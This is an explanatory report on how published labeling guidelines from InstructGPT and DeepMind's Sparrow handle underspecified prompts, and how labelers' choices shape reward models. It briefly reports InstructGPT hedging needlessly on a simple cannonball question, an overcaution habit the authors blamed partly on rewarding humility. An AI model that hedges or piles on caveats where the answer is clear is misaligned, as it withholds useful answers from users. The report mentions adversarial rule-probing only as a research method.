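# How published labeling guidelines, from InstructGPT onward, handle underspecified prompts

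## What a labeler does with an unclear request

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Predicting text differs from answering people, so developers train the model further on human judgments. They pay people, or in open projects ask volunteers, to write, rate or rank replies. These people are called labelers, though research papers also use "rater", "annotator" and "crowdworker", and their written instructions are called labeling guidelines. Most of a typical guideline deals with accuracy, tone and harmful content, but some guidelines also cover requests that leave out something the answer depends on. People often type such requests, and how labelers handle them becomes part of the model's training.

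### From guidelines to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only predicted text, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Later projects adapted this method. It has three steps, and the guidelines play a different role in each.

Training starts with demonstrations, and at this stage the guidelines serve as writing advice. A labeler reads a prompt (the text a user types) and writes the reply a good assistant would give, and the model learns to imitate it. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. If the prompt is "What's the capital?", with no country named, a labeler who writes "Paris" teaches the model to guess the missing detail without saying so, while one who writes "Of which country?" teaches it to ask.

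In the next stage, preference comparison, the labeler ranks several model replies to one prompt. In OpenAI's project, labelers ranked four to nine replies at a time for some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which reply a labeler would prefer. The labeler can apply the guidelines only to the replies shown. If none of the replies to "What's the capital?" asks for clarification, the labeler cannot reward asking, however strongly the guidelines favor it.

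The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts with no labeler involved, so the guidelines affected it only through the reward model's scores. Every exchange in InstructGPT's training ended after a single reply, so a clarifying question never got an answer. The reward model had to score the unanswered question alongside replies that had at least attempted the task.

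DeepMind used written rules more directly in training its 2022 dialogue agent, Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) breaks good behavior down into short rules and describes a separate model that takes the text of a rule and a dialogue as input and estimates whether the agent broke the rule. Sparrow's reinforcement learning therefore used the text of the rules, while InstructGPT's relied only on labelers' rankings.

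InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. They did not test this, and they called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the finished model.

Only some organizations have published their labeling guidelines, meaning that they released the text itself in a paper's appendix, in a linked document or on a website. This excludes manuals leaked from data-labeling vendors, the firms that recruit and manage labelers for AI companies, because outsiders can rarely establish which client or version a leaked manual belonged to. Even a published text may omit instructions that labelers received. Ouyang and colleagues printed only excerpts in their appendix because the full instructions "are very long", and they also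 answered labelers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so some of the working rules may never have been added to the written guidelines.

### Underspecified prompts and their neighbors

An underspecified prompt leaves out something the answer depends on, so two or more replies could each be what the user wanted. "What's the capital?" is one example. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from another, a question in a widely used test set that doesn't specify which championship the user means, what "richest" measures or which date applies. The answer key lists Manchester City, so OpenAI's GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering Leicester City.

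Several other problems resemble underspecification. A prompt can contain a word with several senses. "What is a transformer?" is a complete question, but it could be about an electrical device or a type of neural network. A user can also type one thing while plainly meaning another, as in "What is 70 Fahrenheit in centimeters?", where the user surely meant centigrade. A clarifying question would be pedantic in this case because one reading is so much more likely than the rest.

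A question with a false premise isn't missing any information, and the user may mean it literally. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT the prompt "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", and it offered theories, including one about helping the brain out of its altered state. A good reply has to reject the premise, and choosing a likelier meaning or asking for more detail doesn't do that. Other prompts, such as "then the but which Tuesday", are unintelligible, so a labeler has no candidate readings to choose between.

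Where the unintelligible begins depends on who is reading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied cases in which labelers disagreed about which of two replies was better, and one of their examples is the prompt "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One model reply declared the expression impossible to evaluate, while the other offered a possible interpretation. (Three times nine minus seven is twenty.)

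The line between underspecified prompts and ambiguous word senses is also unclear. Huang and colleagues count a question about "the Giants", which could be a football or a baseball team, as underspecified, while Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, separate ambiguous wording from missing information. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025), a study of how models generate clarifying questions, notes that no taxonomy of ambiguity is widely accepted. This distinction matters little for labeling, since a labeler can treat both kinds of prompt in the same ways. It matters more to distinguish underspecified prompts from mis-asked questions and false premises. Someone skimming a guideline could easily misread an instruction to look past a user's error as a rule about missing information, but that instruction doesn't help with "What's the capital?", which contains no error.

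Estimates of how common underspecified prompts are depend on the definition. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, allowing more than one label per query. About 18% lacked essential information, under 2% were unclear because of an ambiguous word, and 76% were open-ended, like a request to summarize recent work on mRNAs, where many different answers would serve. Huang and colleagues looked only at factual questions and found 16% to 53% underspecified, depending on the collection. Their figures are rough, because their classifier was itself a language model and matched expert labels on 77% of a small hand-checked set. Even 16% would make underspecified prompts routine for labelers, if the prompts in a labeling project resemble those in the test collections.

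### What can happen to an unclear prompt

A labeler might see the prompt "Is coffee good for you?", which Malaviya and colleagues use as their running example. The answer depends partly on whether the user has high blood pressure. One reply praises the antioxidants and the alertness and stops there. Another begins "For a healthy adult, yes in moderation" and adds that people with high blood pressure should be more careful. A third asks whether the user has any health conditions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a question and write a long report on it, similarly sorts replies to underspecified queries by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing a gap.

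The reply that only praises coffee is a guess, meaning that it fills the gap without telling the user. The reply that names the healthy adult is a stated assumption, a term that also covers replies that go through several readings. The reply that asks is a clarifying question. A guess and a stated assumption can both come from inferring intent, in which the labeler or the model picks the most likely meaning and answers that, but only the stated assumption tells the user. Guidelines that only tell labelers to reward inferred intent therefore don't specify which of these two coffee replies labelers should prefer.

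A labeler may also skip the prompt. OpenAI asked its labelers to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip inputs where the task was "very unclear". Other projects allowed skipping for reasons unrelated to clarity. DeepMind's raters could skip tasks to protect their own well-being. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), which the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert adapted in part from OpenAI's instructions, let labelers skip unfamiliar topics.

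When labelers skip a prompt, they produce no demonstration or comparison for it, so they teach the model nothing about the most unclear requests. Such prompts can still turn up in reinforcement learning, where no labeler can skip them. Ouyang and colleagues describe filters for near-duplicates and personal information but mention none for unclear requests. When an unclear prompt does turn up, the reward model has to score replies to it without having trained on rankings for similar prompts.

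Finally, the organization can filter out prompts itself, before or after labeling. HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five people scored each reply, originally left out examples on which they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues recovered the missing judgments and attributed 22% of a sample of the disagreements at least partly to an underspecified task. In a second dataset, MultiPref, the share was 20%. The samples were small, but filtering out disagreements probably removes many underspecified prompts unintentionally.

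The choice among these treatments matters more because models can often tell when something is missing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognized an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it was ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered it directly when simply given the question. Labelers who rewarded direct answers could have caused this habit, but the experiment tested only finished models, so it cannot show the cause.

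### Who wrote the prompt

A labeler's ability to judge a guess about an unclear prompt depends on whether the labeler knows what the person who wrote it wanted. Guidelines seldom discuss this, though the projects differ more in this respect than in the wording of their guidelines.

About four in five of the prompts that InstructGPT's labelers ranked came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface. The labelers did not know who the customers were or what the prompts were for, so they had to infer what was wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler's interpretation could differ from what the user intended. For the demonstrations, OpenAI had too few suitable customer prompts at the start and asked labelers to write their own, which outnumbered customer prompts in the demonstration data by roughly eight to one. For some of these, the labeler wrote an instruction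 together with sample questions and answers, and so knew what the instruction meant.

Other projects divided the work differently. At Anthropic, according to Glaese and colleagues, people wrote the user's side of the conversation and picked between two replies, so they were judging guesses about their own meaning. OpenAssistant, an open project, had volunteers write prompts for other volunteers to answer. For Sparrow's preference comparisons, DeepMind had a model generate the user's turns as well as the agent's, and raters chose the best candidate for both. When a model writes the question, no user meant anything by it, so the rater can only judge what a person typing those words would probably want.

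There is some evidence that not knowing the user distorts labelers' judgments. Malaviya and colleagues collected preferences between pairs of replies, with and without a set of invented facts about the user, such as a medical condition or a travel budget. With the facts, human evaluators agreed with one another about three to five percentage points more often, and model evaluators up to ten. In some pairings the better-ranked model changed. The human gain is modest, and language models invented the facts, so the experiment only approximates knowing the user. Extra scoring questions may not make up for the missing information. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders rate transcripts of other people's conversations with recommendation systems on many separate qualities. They found a strong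 halo effect, with many of the ratings collapsing into one general impression. If that holds for assistants, a separate score for understanding the user would mostly repeat the overall one.

The reward model doesn't preserve the doubt either. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one reply in HelpSteer2 described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a command line and waited for input. Both readings are fair, and the labelers disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one reply in such cases about as decisively as when labelers had agreed, even when the training data included every labeler's vote. In OpenAI's project, such disagreement would usually have gone unnoticed, because most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor to limit costs.

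Lambert's sheet tells labelers to choose whichever answer "you personally find more useful", so they don't have to work out what an absent user meant. The model then learns what labelers would have meant by the same words.

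## InstructGPT, 2022: answer the question the user meant to ask

Much of the one-page excerpt that OpenAI published from its labeling instructions deals with false claims and offensive text. It defines a good output as helpful, truthful and harmless, and a helpful output as one that follows "the user's intention". It then gives six examples of helpful behavior, four of which apply to unclear or incomplete requests. OpenAI wanted labelers to credit a reply for answering the question the user meant to ask, for remembering that users live in many countries, for not inventing context, and for asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. OpenAI did not rank these examples, and they can favor different replies even to ordinary prompts.

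### Which labels the excerpt governed

The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed comes from the instructions for their final evaluations, not for labeling InstructGPT's training data. In those evaluations, labelers judged finished models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The project's GitHub page, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), links to the full instructions, with a note that contractors used them for the final evaluations. The page also links to instructions for rating toxic text, but to none for the training labels.

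OpenAI told labelers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because the researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting those first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left for later work. They also revised the instructions during the project, amending confusing or inconsistent passages and changing the fields that labelers filled in.

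The order of priorities could affect how labelers rate a clarifying question. "Of which country?" makes no claim, so it can't be false, while "Paris" may be wrong for the person who typed "What's the capital?". This gives a labeler who puts truthfulness first some reason to prefer the question. A labeler who puts helpfulness first has less reason to, since the exchange ends there and the user still has no answer. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare the two orderings on unclear prompts, so this is only an inference from the wording. If it is right, the instructions behind the training data gave labelers less reason to prefer clarifying questions than the excerpt does.

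The excerpt also covers only how to judge replies. Labelers who wrote demonstrations had to decide for themselves whether to answer or to ask. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each kind of task, but the published page doesn't show what it told these labelers about that choice.

### Mis-asked questions and missing facts

Labelers were to credit a reply for "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". This assumes that a labeler can identify the one question the user meant, which is sometimes possible. The InstructGPT paper lists some invented but realistic customer prompts, including one that tells the model to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results. InstructGPT couldn't search the web, but the user evidently wanted to know something about cowboys, and a short account of them would come close to answering the intended question. A made-up page of search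 results would match the wording better, but it would break the excerpt's rule against made-up facts.

Another prompt on the list, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", contains no mistake but doesn't say what the career is. A reply with tips for schoolteachers would assume context the prompt doesn't give. Asking about the job would be reasonable, though nothing about the request is confusing. Five ideas that would suit almost anybody meet every criterion on the page, because they answer the request without inventing anything. They are probably less useful to a schoolteacher than advice for schoolteachers would be, but the labeler can't know that a schoolteacher is asking.

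The opening paragraph of the excerpt resolves some ambiguity with the convention that a prompt doesn't have to be an instruction. If a user types several film reviews, each followed by its sentiment, and then a review with no sentiment, the labeler can assume that the task is to supply the missing one. If the prompt is the beginning of a story, the labeler can assume that the user wants the rest. "Johnathan Silver goes to the market every day, and brings back a", which is also on the list, is therefore a story to finish, though it would otherwise look like a message sent by accident. The convention suited the customers, since many prompts for GPT-3 were written in this unfinished style, and it spared labelers from guessing at the kind of task. It doesn't help when the task is clear but the prompt leaves out necessary facts.

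### Football, presidents and an email to Socrates

The excerpt illustrates "internationality" with two examples in which the user has left out a country. "Football" shouldn't mean American football, and "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. The football example replaces one default with another, so a reply about soccer passes even if it doesn't mention the ambiguity. The president example is looser. It counts against a reply that simply names the US president, but a labeler could still credit a reply that asks which country the user means, states an assumption, or gives the presidents of several countries.

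A fixed default can also conflict with the user's intention. OpenAI admitted its early customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group toward their own networks. Since OpenAI is based in California, a fair number of those customers may have meant the American game when they typed "football", and a labeler who followed the football example would misread them. The labelers had little chance of noticing, because they couldn't see the context a prompt came from and few of them seem to have been American. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

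OpenAI illustrates the warning against invented context with two examples. When asked to write a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't write "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend", because the user never mentioned being busy. When asked to write an email to Socrates, it can safely make things up. OpenAI distinguishes the two by whether the invention is "an implied part of the task", but doesn't explain why that matters. One plausible reason is that the user may send the first email to a friend, who will believe what it says about next weekend, whereas nobody will act on an email to Socrates.

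The email example shows labelers which reply to mark down, but not which to prefer. Most invitations call for a yes or a no, and the user has given neither. The model could write something polite and noncommittal, leave a blank for the user to fill, write both versions, or ask, and any of these would avoid the fault. In one of the listed realistic prompts, the customer pastes in a message, adds bullet points for the reply and then requests a detailed one, so some customers had evidently learned to supply the missing facts themselves, though others presumably hadn't. The question of which reply to prefer came up often, since labelers classed 45.6% of customer prompts as requests to generate text, by far the largest category.

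Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made up information in tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, such as summaries. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. Because the prompts in those tasks contain everything the reply needs, these figures don't measure how often InstructGPT would have invented a prior engagement.

### How confusing is "too confusing"?

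A labeler should credit a request for clarification if the instruction is "too confusing", and the reply should also explain what makes it so. Read literally, this is a strict test, since a prompt like "What's the capital?" is underspecified but easy to understand. The word "too" also implies that labelers should tolerate some confusion and expect the model to work through it, as the line on mis-asked questions suggests. Unlike the advice on invented context, the line on clarification has no example, so labelers had to find the threshold for themselves or ask in the project's chat room.

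The framework behind the excerpt set a lower bar for asking questions. In December 2021, three months before the InstructGPT preprint, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI model counts as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues kept the three headings but changed "honest" to "truthful", because judging honesty requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and they had no way to read a model's beliefs. According to the Anthropic paper, a helpful AI should make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as possible. When it needs more information, it should ask relevant follow-up questions and "obtain necessary details". Ideally it should also redirect ill-informed requests, for instance by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly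 language (a very low-level programming language).

Askell and colleagues' reason for asking a clarifying question is that a detail is missing, while the reason given to OpenAI's labelers was that the instruction was hard to follow. "What's the capital?" is easy to follow but doesn't name the country. Many of the prompts this report covers are like that, and for them the OpenAI wording gives a labeler no particular reason to credit a clarifying question.

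Labeling for InstructGPT began well before the Anthropic notes appeared, since OpenAI had released a first version of the model to customers in early 2021, so OpenAI's higher standard should not be read as a response to them. The two groups did overlap, as Amanda Askell, the first author of the Anthropic paper, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper for work she did at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. But the notes describe how an assistant should behave and are not a labeling manual. Anthropic published its instructions for contractors separately.

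The two companies also collected their data differently, which may explain some of the gap. In the setup that Askell and colleagues describe, the person judging the replies was also the one talking to the model, so they could choose a follow-up question and then answer it. When OpenAI's labelers judged a follow-up question, nobody was there to answer it.

OpenAI defined helpfulness as following the user's intention. Askell and colleagues, in an appendix, defined it as always trying to do what is in the humans' best interests. They mentioned carrying out instructions in the way that people intended only under "handleable", a fourth criterion they considered but did not add. OpenAI's examples mostly direct labelers to infer the intention from the prompt, although its definition could have favored clarifying questions, since asking is the surest way to learn what someone intends.

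The rest of the excerpt has labelers mark down answers that are long or rambling, or that repeat information from the question. Stating an assumption usually does a little of both, since it restates the request in a narrower form before answering. A reply that covers four possible meanings is also longer than a reply that covers one. The instructions therefore somewhat favor guessing one meaning, which gives the shortest reply that still answers the question.

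A clarifying question is more likely to rank higher when a mistake could do serious harm. For most tasks in the final evaluations, labelers were to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. OpenAI allowed an exception if the helpful output was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take and doesn't give an age or weight. A reply that confidently gives a dose seems more helpful, but the exception doesn't cover medical advice, so a reply that asks for the patient's age should rank higher. This is the only place in the excerpt where the stakes affect the choice. OpenAI wrote the rule for harmful and untruthful replies, and labelers would have had to infer that it also applies to missing information.

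For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to ask which reply they would prefer to get from a customer assistant. One of the listed prompts opens with a friendly AI assistant and a user who wants to cancel a subscription, and leaves the assistant's next reply for the model to write. The request isn't confusing, so the line on clarification doesn't apply, but the customer-assistant test favors a question because a competent assistant would have to ask which account the user means. For the career prompt, the result of the test depends on the labeler's taste, because some people like an adviser who begins with questions and others would be irritated. The test also puts the labeler in the user's place, as Lambert's later sheet does throughout.

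The labeling form had no place for any of this. Labelers gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction or task. A reply that only asks a question hasn't attempted the task, but it is unclear from the published list of fields whether that counts as failing. After scoring, labelers ranked the outputs, and OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. It then dropped tied pairs when training the reward model, so the model learned nothing from a labeler's judgment that a clarifying question and a decent guess were about equally good.

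### Very unclear prompts

Labelers could also skip a prompt whose task was "very unclear", an option the excerpt omits. Ouyang and colleagues describe it in the preprint's passage on the training tasks, which they left out of the shorter main text of the conference paper. The labeling interface had a Skip button beside Submit, and labelers could also use Skip when they lacked the expertise to judge a reply.

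So a labeler could judge a prompt clear enough to answer, confusing enough to need a clarifying question, or too unclear to label. The difference between "too confusing" and "very unclear" is small, and OpenAI published no example of a prompt that falls between them. One listed prompt reads, in full, "start with where". A labeler might reward a reply that asked what the user wanted, or might just as reasonably press Skip. The two phrases come from different documents, one on final evaluations and one on training, and the training instructions may have drawn the line elsewhere. But if labelers had both in mind, they would have skipped many of the prompts that most plainly called for a clarifying question before anyone could reward a reply that asked one.

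A reward model learns the most about asking for clarification from comparisons where a clarifying question is clearly the best reply. That happens mainly with prompts so unclear that any answer would be a guess, and those are the prompts labelers skip. For the prompts that remain, the labeler has already found a plausible meaning, so a reply that fits it looks like a good answer and a reply that asks for it looks slow. Skipping therefore probably tilted the remaining comparisons toward answering, even if no labeler was biased against questions.

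Plenty of unclear prompts remained all the same. Contractors tagged prompts with various properties as they worked, and the tags include one for ambiguity.

| Prompts | Tag | Share with the tag | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, training | Ambiguous | 5.1% | 12,725 |
| Demonstrations, validation | Ambiguous | 6.4% | 1,653 |
| Comparisons, training | Ambiguous | 7.9% | 33,207 |
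| Comparisons, validation | Ambiguous | 8.0% | 17,887 |
| Final test set | Intent unclear | 7.9% | 3,196 |

If the share held for the whole set, labelers ranked replies to about 2,600 ambiguous prompts for the reward model's training and wrote demonstrations for about 650. The true counts may be lower, because OpenAI changed its tags during the project and labelers did not apply every tag to every prompt. The tag change is also why the last row has a different name. The two 7.9% figures come from different questions about different prompts, so the match is presumably a coincidence. Ouyang and colleagues list the tags without definitions or a count of skipped prompts.

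The demonstration prompts have the lowest share, which makes sense, since labelers wrote almost nine in ten of them. The share is still surprisingly high at 5.1%, perhaps partly because of how OpenAI assembled the set. It turned one labeler's instruction into several training examples by pairing it with different sample questions and answers, so a single ambiguous instruction could count many times. OpenAI based another group of prompts on the purposes customers had given when they applied for access. To protect the applicants, it had a separate labeler turn those purposes into vague, high-level tasks with the specific details removed, and labelers then wrote prompts to match. Some of the vagueness may have carried over.

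All these shares are well below the 18% of test queries that Malaviya and colleagues found to lack essential information, but the definitions and prompts differ. Half of the comparison prompts were longer than 64 tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 50 words), which leaves room for context. Open questions like "What's the capital?" were much shorter, with a median of 18 tokens, but made up only 12.4% of customer prompts. Labelers had also been told to infer an intention, and may rarely have tagged a prompt as ambiguous once they had inferred one.

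If about 7.9% of the reinforcement learning prompts were ambiguous too, the reward model scored replies to roughly 2,500 ambiguous prompts, plus any that a labeler would have skipped.

### Agreement without the user

When two of the labelers who produced the training data compared the same pair of replies, they agreed 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed 73% of the time. The InstructGPT figures cover all prompts together, and agreement on the ambiguous ones may have been lower.

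Labelers could agree with one another and still misread the customer, for example if they all took "football" to mean soccer when the customer meant American football. OpenAI's hiring also favored candidates who read unclear prompts the way its own researchers did. Candidates ranked several outputs for real customer prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the researchers', using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

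Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their discussion, writing that they aligned the model to "the inferred user intention for simplicity". They also point out that a customer who types a prompt into the test interface may be building a product for other people, who may want different things from the customer. A labeler would find it hard to recognize that an unclear prompt is half of a template, to be completed with an end user's text.

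Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers had to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content. Inferring the intention behind an unclear prompt takes much the same kind of speculation, but OpenAI kept that task instead of replacing it with something narrower, such as a yes-or-no field for whether the reply depended on a fact the prompt didn't contain.

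The labelers don't seem to have found the instructions hard to follow. All 19 survey respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The survey was voluntary, fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors answered it, and people may be reluctant to tell an employer that its instructions are unclear. Still, the result suggests that conflicts within the instructions rarely stopped anyone from working. Labelers had a chat room for edge cases and a general instruction to use their best judgment, so they probably settled into habits that the written instructions don't record.

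### Rewarding humility

InstructGPT tended to hedge, which Ouyang and colleagues partly blamed on their own instructions. This habit shows what can happen when a model treats too many questions as incomplete. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, because it depended on the cannonball's size, weight and density, what the pumpkin was made of, the velocity and the distance. It then offered some likelier outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers' own answer was that the pumpkin would probably explode.

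An omission makes a prompt underspecified only if the answer depends on it. The question leaves out the cannonball's weight, but any cannonball at high speed will destroy a pumpkin, and the other missing details the reply lists make no difference either. Still, the reply looks enough like a careful answer to an unclear prompt that a labeler who had learned to reward caution might well have ranked it first. It also looks good next to GPT-3's reply, which said the cannonball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

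The suspected cause is that labelers, whom OpenAI had asked to reward humility, tended to favor outputs that hedged. The reward model would then have learned that hedging scores well, but not when it is warranted, and reinforcement learning would have produced more of it. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to illustrate the fault, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault was. They expected that adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that a model handles badly and add corrected examples to its training, would greatly reduce the hedging.

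The published excerpt has no line about humility. Its closest example discourages hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear". If OpenAI did instruct labelers to reward hedging, it did so in the part of its guidance that the excerpt leaves out, or in the earlier versions that applied to the training data.

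## Sparrow, 2022: clarifying questions and assumptions as separate rules

Six months after the InstructGPT preprint, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, which answers factual questions and can look things up with Google Search. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules for it, all printed in an appendix. Labelers applied the rules one at a time, whereas OpenAI had given its labelers a page of examples to weigh against one another. Of the two rules that bear on underspecified prompts, one mentions clarifying questions and the other forbids assumptions about the user.

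DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls Sparrow a research model and its rules preliminary, and VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* cites Sparrow co-author Geoffrey Irving as saying it was not ready to deploy. Glaese and colleagues write that they did not aim for a complete set of rules, so a missing rule was not necessarily left out on purpose.

### Trying to break one rule

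Sparrow began as DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, with a prompt containing a sample conversation. In a task DeepMind called adversarial probing, a labeler saw a single rule and tried to get the agent to break it in conversation. The labeler then rated the outcome on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind discarded the "unsure" ratings and reduced the others to broken or followed. It kept the rules short and self-contained because labelers saw a different one in each conversation.

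DeepMind collected 14,576 conversations this way and used the ratings to train its rule model, which estimates whether the agent followed a given rule. In a separate preference task, labelers saw an unfinished conversation with several possible next statements and picked the best.

Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether narrow rules help labelers agree, though only for harmful language. Two labelers independently re-rated each of 1,078 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.53 on whether the agent had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken one general rule against harmful statements. This is a fair argument for a narrow rule about unclear requests too, but DeepMind's list doesn't have one.

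### "Stay on topic"

The rule that comes closest to covering underspecified prompts is "stay on topic". Under it, Sparrow's statements should be on-topic "by providing relevant information or asking clarifying questions if the user is unclear". Both "Paris" and "Of which country?" are on-topic replies to "What's the capital?", so a labeler can't fault the agent under this rule for either guessing or asking.

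DeepMind's condition for asking a clarifying question is that the user is unclear, which is easier to meet than OpenAI's "too confusing". "What's the capital?" meets DeepMind's condition, but the rule gives labelers no reason to prefer a clarifying question. Glaese and colleagues derived most of their helpfulness rules from common failures of the prompted model, so this one was probably a response to off-topic replies.

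The next rule, "be receptive", requires the agent to "clearly address the queries from the user". Some labelers would accept "Of which country?" as addressing the query, and others would see it as putting the query off. "Paris" clearly satisfies both rules, so together they slightly favor answering. Labelers are less likely to mark down a stated assumption under these rules than under OpenAI's instructions, which penalized replies that repeated information from the question, because DeepMind's rule on repetition only covers the agent repeating itself.

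| Rule | Category | Ratings | Rated as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on topic | Helpful | 850 | 25% |
| Be receptive | Helpful | 914 | 26% |
| No assumptions about user | Correct | 1,260 | 25% |
| Be plausible | Correct | 932 | 26% |
| No opinions or emotions (most often broken) | Harm | 4,302 | 41% |
| No legal advice (least often broken) | Correct | 1,022 | 8% |

These rates come from conversations in which people tried to make a series of models under development fail, so they don't show how often Sparrow would break a rule in ordinary use. The 850 ratings for "stay on topic" also don't record how the agent complied. The label was the same whether the agent guessed what an unclear user meant or asked, so the rule model had no data from which to learn that asking is better.

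DeepMind reported that people could make the finished Sparrow break a rule in 8% of attempts. That figure covers only the first 18 rules on the list, which include "no assumptions about user" but not the four helpfulness rules, such as "stay on topic".

### Assumptions about the person

The other relevant rule requires the agent not to "make assumptions about the user" and to draw only conclusions "supported by the dialogue". DeepMind filed it under misinformation, beside the rules on plausibility and conspiracy theories. Glaese and colleagues explain that this group covers incorrect statements that labelers might otherwise let pass. Under this grouping, an unsupported assumption about the user is a kind of false claim rather than a misunderstanding of the request.

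The rule seems to cover guesses about the user, rather than guesses about what a question means. If a user asks for ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career and the agent offers tips "for a teacher like you", it has assumed something about the user that the dialogue doesn't support. Answering "Paris" to "What's the capital?" makes no claim about the user. A strict labeler could object that it assumes the user was thinking of France, but the rule's name and category both suggest that it concerns facts about people.

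One of the paper's examples shows a wrong guess that the assumptions rule doesn't cover. When asked what the lines on "your palm" mean, Sparrow replied that it was a computer program and had no body. It took "your" to mean its own palm, though people usually mean palms in general. The reply assumes nothing about the user, and it follows another rule, which forbids pretending to have a body.

The rule does apply when the missing detail is a fact about the user. In another transcript, a user who suspected their husband of having an affair asked about divorce lawyers. The agent offered to find some nearby and linked to a search for lawyers in Birmingham, Alabama. The user had not given a location, and all of DeepMind's labelers lived in the United Kingdom. Glaese and colleagues list the location among the reply's faults. The rule would also cover a guess about a user's age, job or health, but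 not a guess about which championship or file format the user had in mind.

Even for assumptions about the user, the rule works best when the agent states them. A reply to "Is coffee good for you?" that mentions only the benefits of antioxidants depends on the user being healthy, but it contains no statement about the user for a labeler to flag. "Since you're healthy, yes" states the same assumption and clearly breaks the rule. "For a healthy adult, yes" complies because it is conditional. The rule can therefore penalize the more transparent of two guesses, although an assumption stated as a condition is safe.

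In the probing task, each labeler decided alone whether the dialogue supported a conclusion, which can be hard even for the people who wrote the rules. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion, edited from their own chat messages, about a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. Sparrow asked about the user and the kind of person they wanted to meet, and later remarked that the user was looking for a man. One author objected that this assumed the user was a woman. Another replied that Sparrow had assumed only what the user had said, that they wanted a boyfriend. The first author agreed, and then a third found a different fault.

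In some of the published samples, Sparrow handles missing details well. When a user asked when women got the right to vote, without naming a country, it replied that this varied from country to country and gave rough periods. Asked whether Ukraine was safe to visit, it gave the US government's advice and said it was for US citizens. When the user then asked about UK citizens, it gave the British advice. Both replies to the underspecified questions are stated assumptions in the sense used here. No rule required either reply, and the samples don't show how often Sparrow did this because the researchers picked them.

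### Clarifying questions in the prompt

The clearest examples of clarifying questions are in the prompt that DeepMind's researchers wrote for the model, which is separate from the rules they gave to labelers. In the prompt's sample conversation, a user types random letters, and Sparrow replies that this doesn't seem to be a word and asks the user to rephrase. When the user asks it to guess whom they might want to marry, Sparrow first asks about their interests.

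The version of the prompt for searching goes further by including a complete clarifying exchange. The user asks about today's weather, and Sparrow says it doesn't know where they are and asks for a location. The user says London, and Sparrow looks up the forecast. Later the user asks which sport to do in hot weather, and Sparrow notes that this depends on fitness and preferences, then lists some suggestions from an article. The model thus had examples of asking when it could not sensibly proceed and of answering with a caveat when it could.

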